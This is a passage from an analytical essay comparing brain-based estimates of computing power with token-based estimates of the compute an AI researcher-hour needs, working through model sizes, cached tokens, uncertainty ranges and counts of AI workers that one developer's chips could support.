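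Conversions like this are easy to apply to one side of a comparison and forget on the other. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), a later Epoch AI estimate based on the supply of memory for AI chips, converts agents that never stop into full-time employees. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so each agent counts as 4.2 employees. The 33 to 171 million agents that could run at once on memory shipped through 2027 become 140 to 700 million employees. Li and Bye state explicitly that this compares only hours worked, not how much an agent and a person get done in an hour.

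Even with the hours matched, the 20-fold gap is very uncertain. Dividing the ends of Epoch AI's 90% interval by 347,000 gives a range from 1.2 to about 860, even with the brain fixed at exactly 10^15 FLOP/s. Using thinking speed alone would make the gap about 230.

So why 20 here and 500 in the running example? Spread over 19 trillion tokens, 10^25 FLOP comes to 5.3×10^11 FLOP per token, or 2.6 times the example's figure. And if 7 million workers share those tokens, each gets about 340,000 an hour, 9.4 times the example's 36,000. Then

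500 ÷ 2.6 ÷ 9.4 ≈ 20.

Most of the difference comes from the number of tokens per hour.

### Connections, speed and arithmetic

We can also take the brain anchor apart. Carlsmith's main method gives B = S × f × c, where S is the number of synapses, f the spikes per second and c the FLOP per spike. A model running at r tokens per second uses 2 × N × r FLOP/s. Dividing one by the other and pairing the matching terms gives

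G = (S ÷ N) × (f ÷ r) × (c ÷ 2).

S ÷ N compares the number of synapses with the number of active weights. Counting one synapse as equivalent to one weight is a convenience, and the two may not do comparable work. f ÷ r compares how often each is used, which is once per spike for a synapse and once per token for a weight. The last term compares the amount of arithmetic per use.

With 10^14 synapses, one spike per second and 10 FLOP per spike, set against 10^11 active parameters and 10 tokens per second, the result is

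1,000 × 0.1 × 5 = 500.

The gap arises mainly because the brain has a thousand times as many synapses as the model has active weights. The brain uses each connection less often, which reduces the gap by a factor of 10, but does more arithmetic per use, which increases it by a factor of 5.

The product of the first two terms is more certain than either term alone. Carlsmith's ranges also include 10^15 synapses with a spike every ten seconds, which makes the calculation 10,000 × 0.01 × 5, or 500 again. Connections would then still be the main reason for the gap, by a wider margin.

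The number of FLOP per spike affects the gap as much as any other assumption on the brain's side, and there is little evidence for it. The example's gap is 50 at 1 FLOP per spike, 2,000 at Sarpeshkar's figure of 40, and 5,000 at 100. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone*, Marblestone, one of the technical advisers on Carlsmith's project, wasn't sure exactly how Sarpeshkar had arrived at 40. But he thought a model that ignored the shape of the receiving cell's response would produce the wrong output, because it matters whether incoming spikes coincide. That is a good argument for more than 1 FLOP per spike, but not for 40 in particular.

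If we keep the model fixed, the gap is 5 with all three brain inputs at the low ends of their ranges and 50,000 with all three at the high ends.

The formula also leaves out the computation that determines when a neuron fires. At the middle of Carlsmith's range, this computation takes about 10^15 FLOP/s, as much as the synapses in the example. Including it would double the gap to 1,000. To include it and keep B at 10^15, we would have to halve both the synapse and firing estimates.

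Counting time steps instead of spikes would change the picture more. If a brain model had to update every synapse a thousand times a second, f would in effect be 1,000 rather than 1, and the brain's connections would be in use 100 times as often as the model's. At 1 FLOP per update, the gap would be

1,000 × 100 × 0.5 = 50,000.

The brain's slowness reduces the gap only if a synapse costs nothing between spikes.

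On the other side of the ratio, the gap depends on which model we compare with the brain:

| Model | Active parameters | Synapses per active parameter | Gap at 10 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 32 billion | 3,100 | 1,600 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 52 billion | 1,900 | 960 |
| The running example | 100 billion | 1,000 | 500 |
| GPT-5, upper estimate | 300 billion | 330 | 170 |
| Llama 3 405B | 405 billion | 250 | 120 |

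These gaps depend on the assumption that every model needs the same 10 tokens per second, which favors small models. The same problem affects Li and Bye's numbers. The hardware that could run 33 to 171 million agents with the most capable models could run about 1.9 billion with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model. That is 11 to 58 times as many agents, but they would not necessarily do that much more work. A brain-based estimate for the same chips would be the same whichever model they ran.

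### How many tokens would close the gap?

Setting G to 1 gives the number of tokens per hour at which the two estimates agree:

break-even T = 3,600 × B ÷ (2 × N) = 1,800 × B ÷ N.

In the running example, this is 18 million tokens an hour, or 5,000 a second, including the tokens the model reads.

| Brain anchor | N = 5×10^10 | N = 10^11 | N = 3×10^11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 360,000 | 180,000 | 60,000 |
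| 10^15 FLOP/s | 36 million | 18 million | 6 million |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 3.6 billion | 1.8 billion | 600 million |

An agent that processes a few hundred thousand new tokens an hour uses at least as much compute as the low end of Carlsmith's range for the brain, but no token use in the evidence requires nearly as much as the high end.

With the brain anchor at its central value, the estimates of T from human word rates and from AI systems' work give the following gaps for a model with 10^11 active parameters:

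| Basis for T | Tokens per hour | Gap if every token is new | Gap if 90% are cached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average typing | 4,100 | 4,400 | not applicable |
| Epoch AI's thinking speed | 30,000 | 600 | not applicable |
| Davidson's 10 words per second | 48,000 | 380 | not applicable |
| GPT-5 on programming tasks | 0.1 to 1 million | 18 to 180 | 180 to 1,800 |
| Analyst work | 0.9 to 3.8 million | 5 to 20 | 47 to 200 |
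| NanoGPT speedrun, first 22 hours' worth | 15 to 45 million | 0.4 to 1.2 | 4 to 12 |
| One agent-hour, using the median spending at OpenAI | 24 million | 0.75 | 7.5 |

When tokens are counted at human word rates, the brain-based estimate is always hundreds or thousands of times larger than the token-based one. With token counts from the heaviest agent use, the token-based estimate reaches the brain-based one, but only if every token is assumed to need a full pass through the model, which most of them didn't because they were cached.

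The size of the gap depends heavily on the share of tokens that are cached. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that more than 85% of agents' tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, came from cached prompts. The article also cites a call-centre consultancy that found 96% of the input to its own agents was old conversation being reread. If 15% of the tokens in the agent-hour at OpenAI are new, that leaves 3.6 million new tokens and a gap of 5. If only 4% are new, that leaves about 1 million and a gap of 19.

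Two other corrections would bring the estimates closer together. Attention to a long cached text might double the computation, and the model behind those agent-hours might have 3×10^11 active parameters instead of 10^11. Together they would reduce the gap from a factor of 7.5 to about 1.3. So it seems quite possible that an hour of agent time at OpenAI in August 2026 used about as much computation as a brain-hour, although an agent-hour isn't a researcher-hour.

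The forum post *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* originally assumed that a day's work takes 140 million tokens, or 17.5 million an hour. In the running example's model, an hour's tokens would use 97% of a brain-hour, which is almost exactly break-even. The revised figure of about 10 million tokens a day gives a 14-fold gap.

### When the token-based estimate is larger

A 2024 forum post on how many copies of an artificial general intelligence (an AI system that could do virtually any professional's work) its developer could run produced a much more extreme reversal. One of its methods assumes that the computation needed to train a model and the computation it uses per token keep a fixed ratio as models grow. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took 3.14×10^23 FLOP to train and uses 3.5×10^11 per token, a ratio of about 900 billion to one. The post applies this to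 a training run of 2×10^29 FLOP, roughly the largest that Epoch AI had thought possible by 2030:

2×10^29 ÷ (9×10^11) ≈ 2.2×10^17 FLOP per token.

At Davidson's rate of 10 words (13.3 tokens) per second, one worker needs 3×10^18 FLOP/s, which is 3,000 times the brain anchor. If the developer spent 100 days on training, its chips must supply about 2.3×10^22 FLOP/s. They could then run about 7,800 workers by the token-based estimate, or 23 million by the brain anchor.

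A model that uses 2.2×10^17 FLOP per token has 1.1×10^17 active parameters, more than 100 times even the high estimate of the brain's synapses. This implausible size results from fixing the ratio of training computation to computation per token at 900 billion. Training a model with N active parameters on D tokens takes 6 × N × D FLOP, and running it takes 2 × N FLOP per token, so the ratio is 3 × D. A ratio of 900 billion therefore means training on 300 billion tokens, as GPT-3 did, however large the model is, and all the extra training computation goes into making the model bigger.

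The post describes the fixed-ratio method as its least appealing. With a ratio taken from GPT-4, the method gives about 52,000 workers, or 518,000 if only a tenth of the parameters are active. (The parameter count is a widely repeated estimate, since OpenAI hasn't published one.) This population stays the same whatever the size of the training run, while the brain-based count rises with the hardware. On the chips that trained GPT-4, the brain-based count is only about 2,400 workers, which is lower than the ratio-based count, as usual. It rises to 23 million on enough chips for the 2×10^29 FLOP run, exceeding both ratio-based figures.

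A more realistic assumption is that developers divide extra computation between a larger model and more data. Under the Chinchilla rule, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, a model makes the best use of a training budget with about 20 training tokens per parameter. For a run of 2×10^29 FLOP this means

6 × N × 20N = 120 × N² = 2×10^29, so N ≈ 4.1×10^13.

At 10 tokens per second, the model uses

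2 × 4.1×10^13 × 10 ≈ 8×10^14 FLOP/s.

That is thousands of times less than the fixed ratio gives, and below the brain anchor by a factor of only 1.2. For a model trained on roughly 2×10^25 FLOP, as GPT-4 was, the same rule gives a gap of about 120. The model's size grows with the square root of the training budget, so each fourfold increase in training doubles the size and halves the gap.

The near-match at 2×10^29 holds only at human word rates. If the same model needed a million new tokens an hour, as GPT-5 does at the top of Epoch AI's range for programming, it would use 2.3×10^16 FLOP/s, about 23 times the brain anchor. The token-based estimate can therefore exceed the brain-based one for a very large model that reasons at length, even under ordinary assumptions about training.

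The forum post also considers models that need between 10 and 10,000 times as many tokens as a person for the same work. In the running example, a factor of 500 would close the gap, and a factor of 10,000 would make the token-based estimate 20 times larger than the brain-based one. But the post then divides all its population estimates by the same factors, including the brain-based estimate, which doesn't involve tokens, so the gap stays the same. The brain-based population estimate might need to be reduced if software is less efficient than a brain, but there is no reason for that reduction to match the one for extra tokens.

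It is unclear whether models will grow enough for any of this to happen. Developers have recently been reducing active parameters by using mixture-of-experts models, and Kimi K2.6 would need over a thousand times its active parameters to reach 4.1×10^13. Epoch AI also found that the price of a given level of performance on tests of mathematics, science and games of skill had fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Some of that drop may come from cheaper chips or lower margins, but any part that comes from using less computation widens the gap for work of a fixed quality, because the brain anchor does not change.

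### How much each input matters

To illustrate how the uncertainties combine, suppose that the inputs are independent and log-normally distributed, and that each plausible range covers 90% of the probability. Neither Carlsmith nor Epoch AI published these ranges as 90% intervals for this purpose, and T's range is a rounded version of the evidence, from human word rates to agents with mostly new tokens.

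The midpoints on a logarithmic scale are 10^15 FLOP/s for B, 1.2×10^11 for N and 320,000 for T. They give a central gap of

1,800 × 10^15 ÷ (1.2×10^11 × 3.2×10^5) ≈ 47,

or about 50. Each range extends some number of orders of magnitude to either side of its midpoint: 2 for B, 0.39 for N and 1.5 for T. Independent uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(2² + 0.39² + 1.5²) ≈ 2.53 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 340.

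The 90% range for the gap therefore runs from about 0.1 to 16,000. There is about a 14% probability that the token-based estimate is the larger one, and just under a 50% probability that the gap is between 10 and 1,000, where published comparisons often fall.

| Input | 90% range | Gap at the low end | Gap at the high end | Share of the variance | 90% range of the gap if we knew this input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
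| Brain anchor, B | 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s | 0.5 | 4,600 | 62% | 1.3 to 1,600 |
| Tokens per researcher-hour, T | 10^4 to 10^7 | 1,500 | 1.5 | 35% | 0.4 to 5,100 |
| Active parameters, N | 5×10^10 to 3×10^11 | 110 | 19 | 2% | 0.15 to 15,000 |

The third and fourth columns change one input at a time and keep the others at their midpoints. The last column fixes an input at its midpoint and lets the other two vary.

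Knowing GPT-5's active parameter count would barely reduce the uncertainty about the size of the gap. Settling the brain anchor would reduce it most, but the high end of the range would still be more than 1,000 times the low end because of the uncertainty about tokens.

The ranking of the sources of uncertainty depends on the ranges chosen. For someone who trusts the brain estimate more and narrows B to between 10^14 and 10^16, T becomes the largest source, with 66% of the variance against 29% for B. N's share is tiny partly because its range covers only one model from 2025. Using the 4.1×10^13 parameters of the hypothetical compute-optimal model would lower the central gap to 0.14.

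Independence is a less plausible assumption for model size (N) and token count (T) than for the brain anchor. Smaller models often need more tokens to do the same work, so errors in N and T would partly cancel. Even if those errors were perfectly negatively correlated, the gap's range would narrow only to 0.2 to 9,000, because the brain anchor contributes most of the spread.

The assumption of a log-normal distribution probably matters more. It puts the chance that matching the brain takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s at less than one in a million. Carlsmith says only that the chance is below 10%, which suggests he doesn't consider it negligible, so the true distribution very likely has a longer upper tail than the table implies. If the requirement were 10^21 FLOP/s and the other inputs were at their midpoints, the gap would be about 47 million.

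## Should the two methods be expected to agree?

There is no strong reason to expect the two methods to agree. Carlsmith estimates how much computing power would be enough for anything a human brain can do. A token-based estimate gives the computation that a particular model uses on particular work. Both figures could be correct even if one is hundreds of times the other. It is harder to tell whether the gap means that the brain uses far more computation than research needs or that the model does far less than a researcher.

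### Enough for any task, or the least for one

Carlsmith's example tasks include reviewing a paper for *Nature* within a week, about as well as an average reviewer, and getting a perfect score on new problems from the Putnam mathematics competition within six hours. His budget has to be enough for the most demanding task, but not for a "superbrain" that is ready to do everything as well as the best person at it.

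So the budget is probably more than most tasks need. It may even be more than the hardest task needs, because it comes from studying a single system that can do the task. Carlsmith compares this to planning a bridge across a river when you know of only one other bridge there. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, but you don't know whether fewer would do.

Suppose someone builds another bridge nearby with 200 bricks. If it carries the same traffic, the old bridge used 500 times as many bricks as it needed, but if it carries only pedestrians, we learn very little about how many bricks a road bridge needs. Like the brick count for the new bridge, a token-based estimate shows that a certain amount of computation is enough for the work the model actually did. Where a model matches a researcher, the lower of the two estimates is the better guide to the minimum computation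 needed.

If the old bridge is made of steel, we could also ask how many bricks are "equivalent" to it. Carlsmith thinks this question has no answer until we say what we want to know, and that the same is true of the FLOP/s "equivalent" to a brain. He lists four things people might mean:

1. the FLOP/s needed to perform the brain's tasks by any method
2. the FLOP/s needed to perform them in a sufficiently brain-like way
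3. the FLOP/s needed by a system that some realistic training process or engineering effort could find
4. some other analogy with computers that people have built.

All four have problems. The first is hard to estimate from examples, for the reason the bridge illustrates. The second needs a non-arbitrary standard for what counts as brain-like, and the third depends on which systems can be found. He suspects that the fourth either reduces to one of the first two or raises its own questions. He avoids these problems in his own estimate by looking only for a compute budget that is big enough in principle.

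The token-based estimate comes closest to the third meaning, because the model it uses already exists. This is an advantage over the brain anchor, which assumes software that perhaps nobody knows how to write, but it applies only to work that models can already do.

### Could the brain be close to the minimum?

Paul Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy on the project, expected the brain to be a better guide to the minimum than the bridge analogy suggests. He thought the brain would perform at least some tasks nearly optimally while using most of its resources, so a machine couldn't do those tasks with much less computation. Carlsmith reports this view but did not investigate it.

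If an hour of research were such a task, every model that could do it would need roughly a brain-hour of computation, whatever its design. METR's NanoGPT speedrun experiment provides a rough test. With 90% of tokens cached, the agents used about 3×10^17 to 9×10^17 FLOP for each researcher-hour of progress. That is 4 to 12 times less than a brain-hour at the central value, which is evidence against Christiano's view for this kind of research. But if the correct brain anchor were 10^14 FLOP/s, a brain-hour would be 3.6×10^17 FLOP, and the agents would have used about as much as the brain or somewhat more. The anchor is therefore too uncertain for this result to confirm or refute Christiano's view.

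The brain's design saves energy and space, but it doesn't necessarily save arithmetic. The brain had to fit into a skull, run on about 20 watts, grow from a small genome and work with slow, unreliable cells, and evolution couldn't start again with a new design. Carlsmith takes these constraints as a reason to think that computers could do much of the brain's work more easily. However, evolution may have exploited physical and chemical processes that are easy for a cell but take many FLOP to imitate, which would raise the requirement.

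### What a brain-hour includes

The brain-based estimate includes the computation a researcher's brain does to see, move and keep balance during work, while the token-based estimate covers only what a model reads and writes. Some of the gap may therefore come from brain functions that contribute nothing to research.

The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement, is the obvious part to leave out of a brain-based estimate. It has about 69 billion neurons, around 80% of the brain's total. A few people are born without one, and some reports describe only mild effects on their intelligence, though other researchers dispute this and some patients have severe impairments. But leaving it out would lower the estimate by much less than 80%, because it accounts for only about 10% of the brain's mass and less than 10% of its energy use, and most of its neurons have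 relatively few synapses.

The saving depends on which part of the calculation we use. If synapses are spread in proportion to mass, removing the cerebellum takes about 10% off the computation for synapses, and the gap in the running example falls from 500 to 450. If we also include 10^15 FLOP/s for working out when neurons fire, the original gap is 1,000. Removing 80% of the neurons then leaves

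0.9×10^15 + 0.2×10^15 = 1.1×10^15 FLOP/s

out of 2×10^15, so the gap falls to 550.

Larger cuts rely on more speculative evidence. Carlsmith cites a 2004 study of 71 patients who had one half of the cerebral cortex removed or disconnected to treat severe epilepsy. Among the 53 with the relevant scores, 34 had IQ changes of less than 15 points. This doesn't show that half a brain is enough for research, because the diseased half may have been contributing little before the operation, and doing research is different from taking an IQ test.

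We could also count only the regions involved in language. In an online debate about GPT-3, one writer estimated that these make up roughly a tenth of the cortex. Since the cortex makes up about 80% of the brain's mass, that is about 8% of the brain.

| Part of the brain counted | Assumed share of 10^15 FLOP/s | Gap in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 100% | 500 |
| Everything except the cerebellum | 90% | 450 |
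| Half the brain | 50% | 250 |
| Language areas only | 8% | 40 |

Counting only the relevant regions might therefore narrow the gap by a factor of 2, or by a little over 10 if research needed only the language areas. The latter seems very unlikely, since a researcher also has to read graphs, remember earlier results and decide what to try next. To remove the 500-fold gap completely, research would have to use only 0.2% of the brain. Carlsmith guessed that naming the object in a photograph uses 0.01% to 0.1%, but research needs a much wider range of abilities. He doubts that leaving out unneeded regions would reduce the total by even a factor of ten.

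All these shares are rough, because mass is a poor measure of computation. The main brain estimate counts operations only when a spike arrives, so removing a region that is quiet during research would lower the total by less than the region's share of the mass suggests. Removing a busy region, such as one that processes vision, could lower it by more.

The debate about GPT-3 shows how easily other assumptions can hide the effect of choosing a region. One participant took 10^13 FLOP/s for the brain, assigned a tenth to language and assumed that 0.3 seconds of this activity did about as much useful thinking as two passes through GPT-3. The language areas would then use

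10^13 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 3×10^11 FLOP,

compared with the roughly 8×10^11 that another participant calculated for GPT-3. At Carlsmith's central value, the same calculation gives 3×10^13 FLOP for the brain, nearly 40 times GPT-3's figure. The close match in the debate owes more to the low estimate for the whole brain, which was a hundred times below Carlsmith's, than to counting only the language areas.

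### Learning while working

The brain's connections change as it works, while a model's weights stay fixed once its training ends. Carlsmith includes learning in his estimate. If learning takes as much computation as passing signals between neurons, leaving it out would cut the estimate by about half. We could instead count learning for the model too. A training pass takes about 6N FLOP per token, compared with 2N for ordinary use, so a model that learned from every token would use three times as much computation. In the running example, the gap would fall from a factor of 500 to about 170.

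Learning may also explain why the brain has so many connections. The participant who calculated GPT-3's 8×10^11 FLOP also estimated that the brain's language areas use 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP over 30 years (about 10^9 seconds). Training GPT-3 took about 3×10^23 FLOP and used nearly a thousand times as much text. On this view, the brain is like a very large network trained on little data, because an animal can grow synapses easily but has limited experience to learn from. Developers have plenty of text, so they can train a smaller network for longer and then run it with less computation per token.

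This would be a good explanation of the largest term in the gap, the thousand synapses for every active weight in the running example. The brain would be using computation every second so that it can learn quickly, while the developer would have done the equivalent computation once, during training. The participant who compared 0.3 seconds of brain activity with two passes through GPT-3 doubted this, and thought GPT-3 got more thinking out of each FLOP than the brain did. That comparison can't settle the question, because it depends on the same uncertain brain estimate and treats a stretch of brain activity as equal to a pass through a model.

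A model that can't learn on the job has to reread what a researcher would remember, so T already reflects some of the extra computation that not learning requires. So we shouldn't subtract learning from the brain-based estimate and assume that the model needs the same number of tokens for the remaining work. A model that learned continually would use more computation per token but might need fewer tokens.

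### Are current models cheap because they do less?

So far we have looked for things the brain does that research might not need. The gap could also come from the other side, if a model's token is worth less than a token of human thought. The 2024 forum post that estimated how many copies of an artificial general intelligence its developer could run calls this "capabilities per token". We can define it as

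capability per token = human tokens needed ÷ model tokens needed

for the same work. It is the inverse of k, the conversion factor between human and model tokens, so

T = h × 3,600 ÷ capability per token,

where h is the human rate in tokens per second. At 10 tokens per second and a capability per token of 1, T is 36,000. If capability per token is 0.01, the model needs a hundred tokens for every human one, and T becomes

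36,000 ÷ 0.01 = 3.6 million.

The computation per researcher-hour rises from 7.2×10^15 to 7.2×10^17 FLOP, and the gap shrinks from 500 to 5.

The formula in the forum post divides the available computation by both the computation per copy and capabilities per token. It should multiply by capabilities per token, because the printed version gives a larger population for a less capable model. With a capability per token of 0.1, for example, the printed formula would raise one of the post's estimates from 130,776 copies to 1.3 million. The post's own table correctly lowers it to 13,077.

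The evidence on token use gives a rough idea of which values are realistic. The human rate in the table is 30,000 tokens an hour, which is Epoch AI's assumed thinking speed. The gaps are for a model with 10^11 active parameters.

| Work | Model tokens per hour of human work | Capability per token | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating a difficult text, the invented example | 1,300 | 23 | 14,000 |
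| GPT-5 on programming tasks | 0.1 to 1 million | 0.03 to 0.3 | 18 to 180 |
| NanoGPT speedrun, counting only new tokens | 1.5 to 4.5 million | 0.007 to 0.02 | 4 to 12 |

A value of 0.01 is therefore quite plausible for research. The gap also shrinks down the table, as the work becomes less routine. We would expect this pattern if current models need little compute mainly for work that is easy for them.

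But three rows are weak evidence of a trend. They involve different models and different ways of counting tokens, and the first is only an illustration. Models may also use many tokens on research because they are still bad at it. If so, better training could reduce T without bringing a model's total computation any closer to the brain's.

The forum post suggests averaging capabilities per token over different kinds of work and treating an average of about 1 as roughly human-level, which can be very misleading. Suppose a job consists of an hour of translation, which takes the model 1,300 tokens, and an hour of difficult programming, which takes it a million. The two capabilities per token are 23 and 0.03, and their average of about 11.5 makes the model look far more efficient than a person. The correct method is to add up the tokens before dividing. The model needs just over a million tokens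 for work that takes a person 60,000, so its overall capability per token is about 0.06.

For work that a model can't do at all, capability per token is zero, so the token-based estimate has no finite value. The brain-based estimate is still finite, but it assumes that someone finds the right software.

### Could a brain's budget run a model at thousands of tokens per second?

Erdil (2024), in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, treats the gap as a sign of how much the brain does. He was responding to the argument that AI systems think millions of times faster than people because a chip's clock ticks about a billion times a second, while neurons fire at most about a hundred times. In the comments, Erdil recalls Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, making this comparison in a 2010 debate with the economist Robin Hanson.

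Erdil argues that clock speed is the wrong measure because a chip can't do anything useful for a language model in one tick. On an Nvidia A100, even a small matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, and one that makes good use of the chip takes about 100. A typical model has around 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that have to happen one after the other. A token therefore takes about

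100 × 2 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds,

which limits the model to 50 tokens per second in a single line of text.

He then compares the amounts of arithmetic. The best models of the time used roughly 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP per token. With 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, this gives

10^15 ÷ 10^12 = 1,000 and 10^15 ÷ 10^11 = 10,000

tokens per second. A computer with the brain's budget could run one of these models far faster than anyone reads or talks. Erdil concludes that there was no meaningful sense in which models thought faster than people.

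The running example breaks even at 5,000 tokens per second, which is 500 times the assumed human rate of 10. Someone estimating the compute for a researcher-hour might conclude that AI labour needs only 1/500 of the compute that the brain-based estimate implies. Erdil would conclude that the brain does much more in a second than the model does. The arithmetic is consistent with both conclusions because it doesn't measure whether a FLOP in the brain achieves as much as a FLOP in the model.

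One commenter objected that FLOP/s measures the calculations a user can get out of a chip, but for a brain it is an estimate of the work going on inside. A computer might produce the same results as the brain with far less work, for instance by skipping steps that don't affect the outcome, using lower precision or storing results it will need again. Erdil agreed that this was possible. He replied that a future model might match GPT-4 with a tenth of the computation, but it would still make sense to care how much computation GPT-4 uses today, and that the same was true of the brain.

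That is a fair answer for comparing two existing systems. It is less useful for estimating how much compute an artificial researcher would need, because a company would have no reason to run an inefficient copy of the brain if a better algorithm were available. The objection again rests on the difference between a sufficient and a minimum compute budget, and it is a reason to think 10^15 FLOP/s could be too high.

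Other commenters compared speeds on work that both people and models can do. One calculated that a model producing 50 tokens per second could write 18,000 lines of code an hour, easily a hundred times as many as an average developer. Erdil accepted that models could be faster than people, but said that quality mattered too. GPT-4 produced tokens more slowly than GPT-3.5 but was better at difficult tasks. A program that printed random words would be faster than either, and a calculator would think faster than GPT-4 by a measure that ignored quality.

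His point about quality is right, but it doesn't justify the claim that models are not faster in any meaningful sense. If a model writes a program in a minute and a person takes longer to write it to the same standard, the model is faster at that task. Their speeds can't be compared on tasks that only the person can do. One commenter said that current models and people do different things at different speeds.

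Commenters also discussed whether extra computation can make up for lower quality. Erdil pointed to chess in 1997, when Deep Blue, running on a supercomputer, was about as strong as the world champion Garry Kasparov. He argued that programs on ordinary computers could also have matched top players if given far more time per move. Another commenter doubted this, because home computers had very little memory and people got more out of extra thinking time by concentrating on the most promising moves. This doubt is important for research, where a model with a capability per token of 0.01 on short tasks might not be able to finish a long project even with a hundred times as many tokens, because its mistakes could accumulate.

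Some commenters thought serial speed, the rate at which a system can take steps that depend on one another, mattered more than total computation. One argued that if AI researchers could work 10 to 100 times as fast as people, decades of progress could happen in a year. Another replied that experiments would slow them down. In his example, an AI system designs a new engine almost instantly, but building and testing the prototypes takes two months. Ten rounds would take 20 months, compared with perhaps a century for human engineers. Serial speed could therefore greatly affect the pace of research, even though it doesn't change the computation needed for each researcher-hour.

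### Adjusting the brain anchor

Carlsmith wrote his report partly for his colleague Ajeya Cotra, who was studying when developers would be able to train different kinds of AI system. In 2020 she drafted a report on biological anchors, which are estimates of AI's computing needs based on living things. Her central estimate for an AI system that could transform the economy was about 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times Carlsmith's central value. She reasoned that the first such systems would probably be somewhat less efficient than brains, which evolution has had a very long time to improve.

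With this adjustment, the brain-based estimate becomes

10^16 × 3,600 = 3.6×10^19 FLOP per researcher-hour,

and the gap in the running example grows from 500 to 5,000. The economic model *GATE* makes a larger adjustment for the same reason, to about 3×10^16 FLOP/s.

The adjustment changes what the number means as well as its size. Carlsmith's 10^15 is an amount of computation that would probably be enough with the right software, while Cotra's 10^16 is a guess at how much the software people actually create will need. Cotra's figure is therefore more suitable for forecasting, but it relies on a judgement about how good future designs will be. Current models need far less computation than either figure for the work they can do. This is evidence against applying the tenfold adjustment to that work, though it leaves open how much computation a system would need to do everything a researcher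 does.

### Should we use the brain at all?

Yudkowsky rejected the brain-based approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that we can't infer how much an AI system needs from how much a brain needs. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. The computation an AI system needs depends on the algorithms its designers know, and it falls as they find better ones.

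This is a convincing objection to treating 10^15 FLOP/s as the computing power an artificial researcher will need. It is less damaging to Carlsmith's own claim, which is only that this amount would probably be enough. But a company can't work out how much computing power its artificial researchers will need from an amount that is enough for unknown software, so Yudkowsky's objection still applies to most practical uses of the number.

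The objection also applies to token-based estimates that start from the speed of human thought. These are biological anchors too, but they count words instead of synapses. Only estimates based on the tokens that AI systems actually use avoid the problem.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, replied that he valued biological anchors mainly for putting rough bounds on when powerful AI might arrive and didn't expect them to give a precise date. A forum commenter writing around 2023 defended their record. The commenter estimated that GPT-3, which was beginning to show human-like abilities, would use about 10^12 FLOP/s at one token per second. The brain's 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s was only two to three orders of magnitude higher, and the commenter didn't think this was a coincidence. The commenter considered the anchors a pretty good guide compared with what people might have expected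 beforehand, but thought they were becoming less useful as powerful AI came closer, because they could predict dates to within ten years at best.

Even if that defence is right, an anchor can be good enough for forecasting dates and still be a poor way to count workers. Suppose the computing power available to AI developers grows fourfold a year, roughly the historical pace for the largest training runs. An error of a factor of 500 then moves a forecast by

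log(500) ÷ log(4) ≈ 4.5 years.

The same error makes an estimate of how many researchers a company can run this year too high or too low by a factor of 500.

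## Which estimate should be used to count AI researchers?

For work that today's AI systems can finish, the best estimate is based on the tokens they use. The brain-based estimate is more useful for systems nobody has built yet, though only as a rough guide. The choice matters because the same chips can appear to support anywhere from a few hundred thousand to well over a hundred million researchers.

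### Four counts from the same chips

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's chips delivered 10^25 FLOP a day for running models in October 2025. If all of it went to AI researchers who each supply eight hours of work a day, the number of researchers would be 10^25 divided by the FLOP for eight researcher-hours. The table's token-based counts assume a model with 10^11 active parameters and a full pass through it for every token.

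| Basis | Tokens per hour | FLOP per researcher-hour | Eight-hour researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain anchor of 10^15 FLOP/s | not applicable | 3.6×10^18 | 350,000 |
| Human thought at 10 tokens per second | 36,000 | 7.2×10^15 | 174 million |
| GPT-5 on programming tasks, near the middle of its range | 300,000 | 6×10^16 | 21 million |
| One agent-hour at OpenAI, August 2026 | 24 million | 4.8×10^18 | 260,000 |

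The estimate of 350,000 AI researchers assumes software that nobody has written. The estimate of 174 million is best treated as an upper limit for research, because it assumes a capability per token of 1.

The 21 million figure means only that OpenAI's chips could process enough tokens each day to finish 21 million working days' worth of tasks like METR's. Epoch AI's own estimate of 7 million workers relies largely on the same evidence but implies more computation per token.

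The last row counts hours of agent running time rather than hours of human work. If 90% of the tokens were cached, the count would rise to 2.6 million. The first and last rows are close only by coincidence, since the first is for hypothetical software and the last is for heavy use of existing models.

Prices offer another way to count. Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, estimates that half an hour on an H100 replaces an hour of expert labour, on tasks that models already solve. About $80 of spending at API prices did the work of 13 human hours, or roughly $6 per hour, and $6 was about half the hourly price of renting an H100. For OpenAI's 480,000 H100 equivalents this gives

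480,000 × 24 ÷ 0.5 ÷ 8 ≈ 2.9 million

eight-hour workers. The method needs no guess about active parameters, but it treats the API price as the cost of the chips. If the price includes a large profit margin, the chips could support more workers.

Milkweed applied the ratio to the roughly 4 million H100 equivalents in the world at the end of 2024 and got 8 million workers, about 1% of the world's billion knowledge workers. Because those 8 million work around the clock, they are equivalent to 34 million people working 40-hour weeks, or 3.4% of knowledge workers.

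### Davidson's two methods

Tom Davidson has used both tokens and the brain, for different systems. In a blog post about GPT-4, he assumed that OpenAI had trained the model with 3×10^25 FLOP over 115 days, which takes chips that deliver 3×10^18 FLOP/s. The Chinchilla rule then implied 5×10^11 parameters and 10^12 FLOP per token. At 10 tokens per second for each copy, the training chips could run

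3×10^18 ÷ (10^12 × 10) = 300,000 copies.

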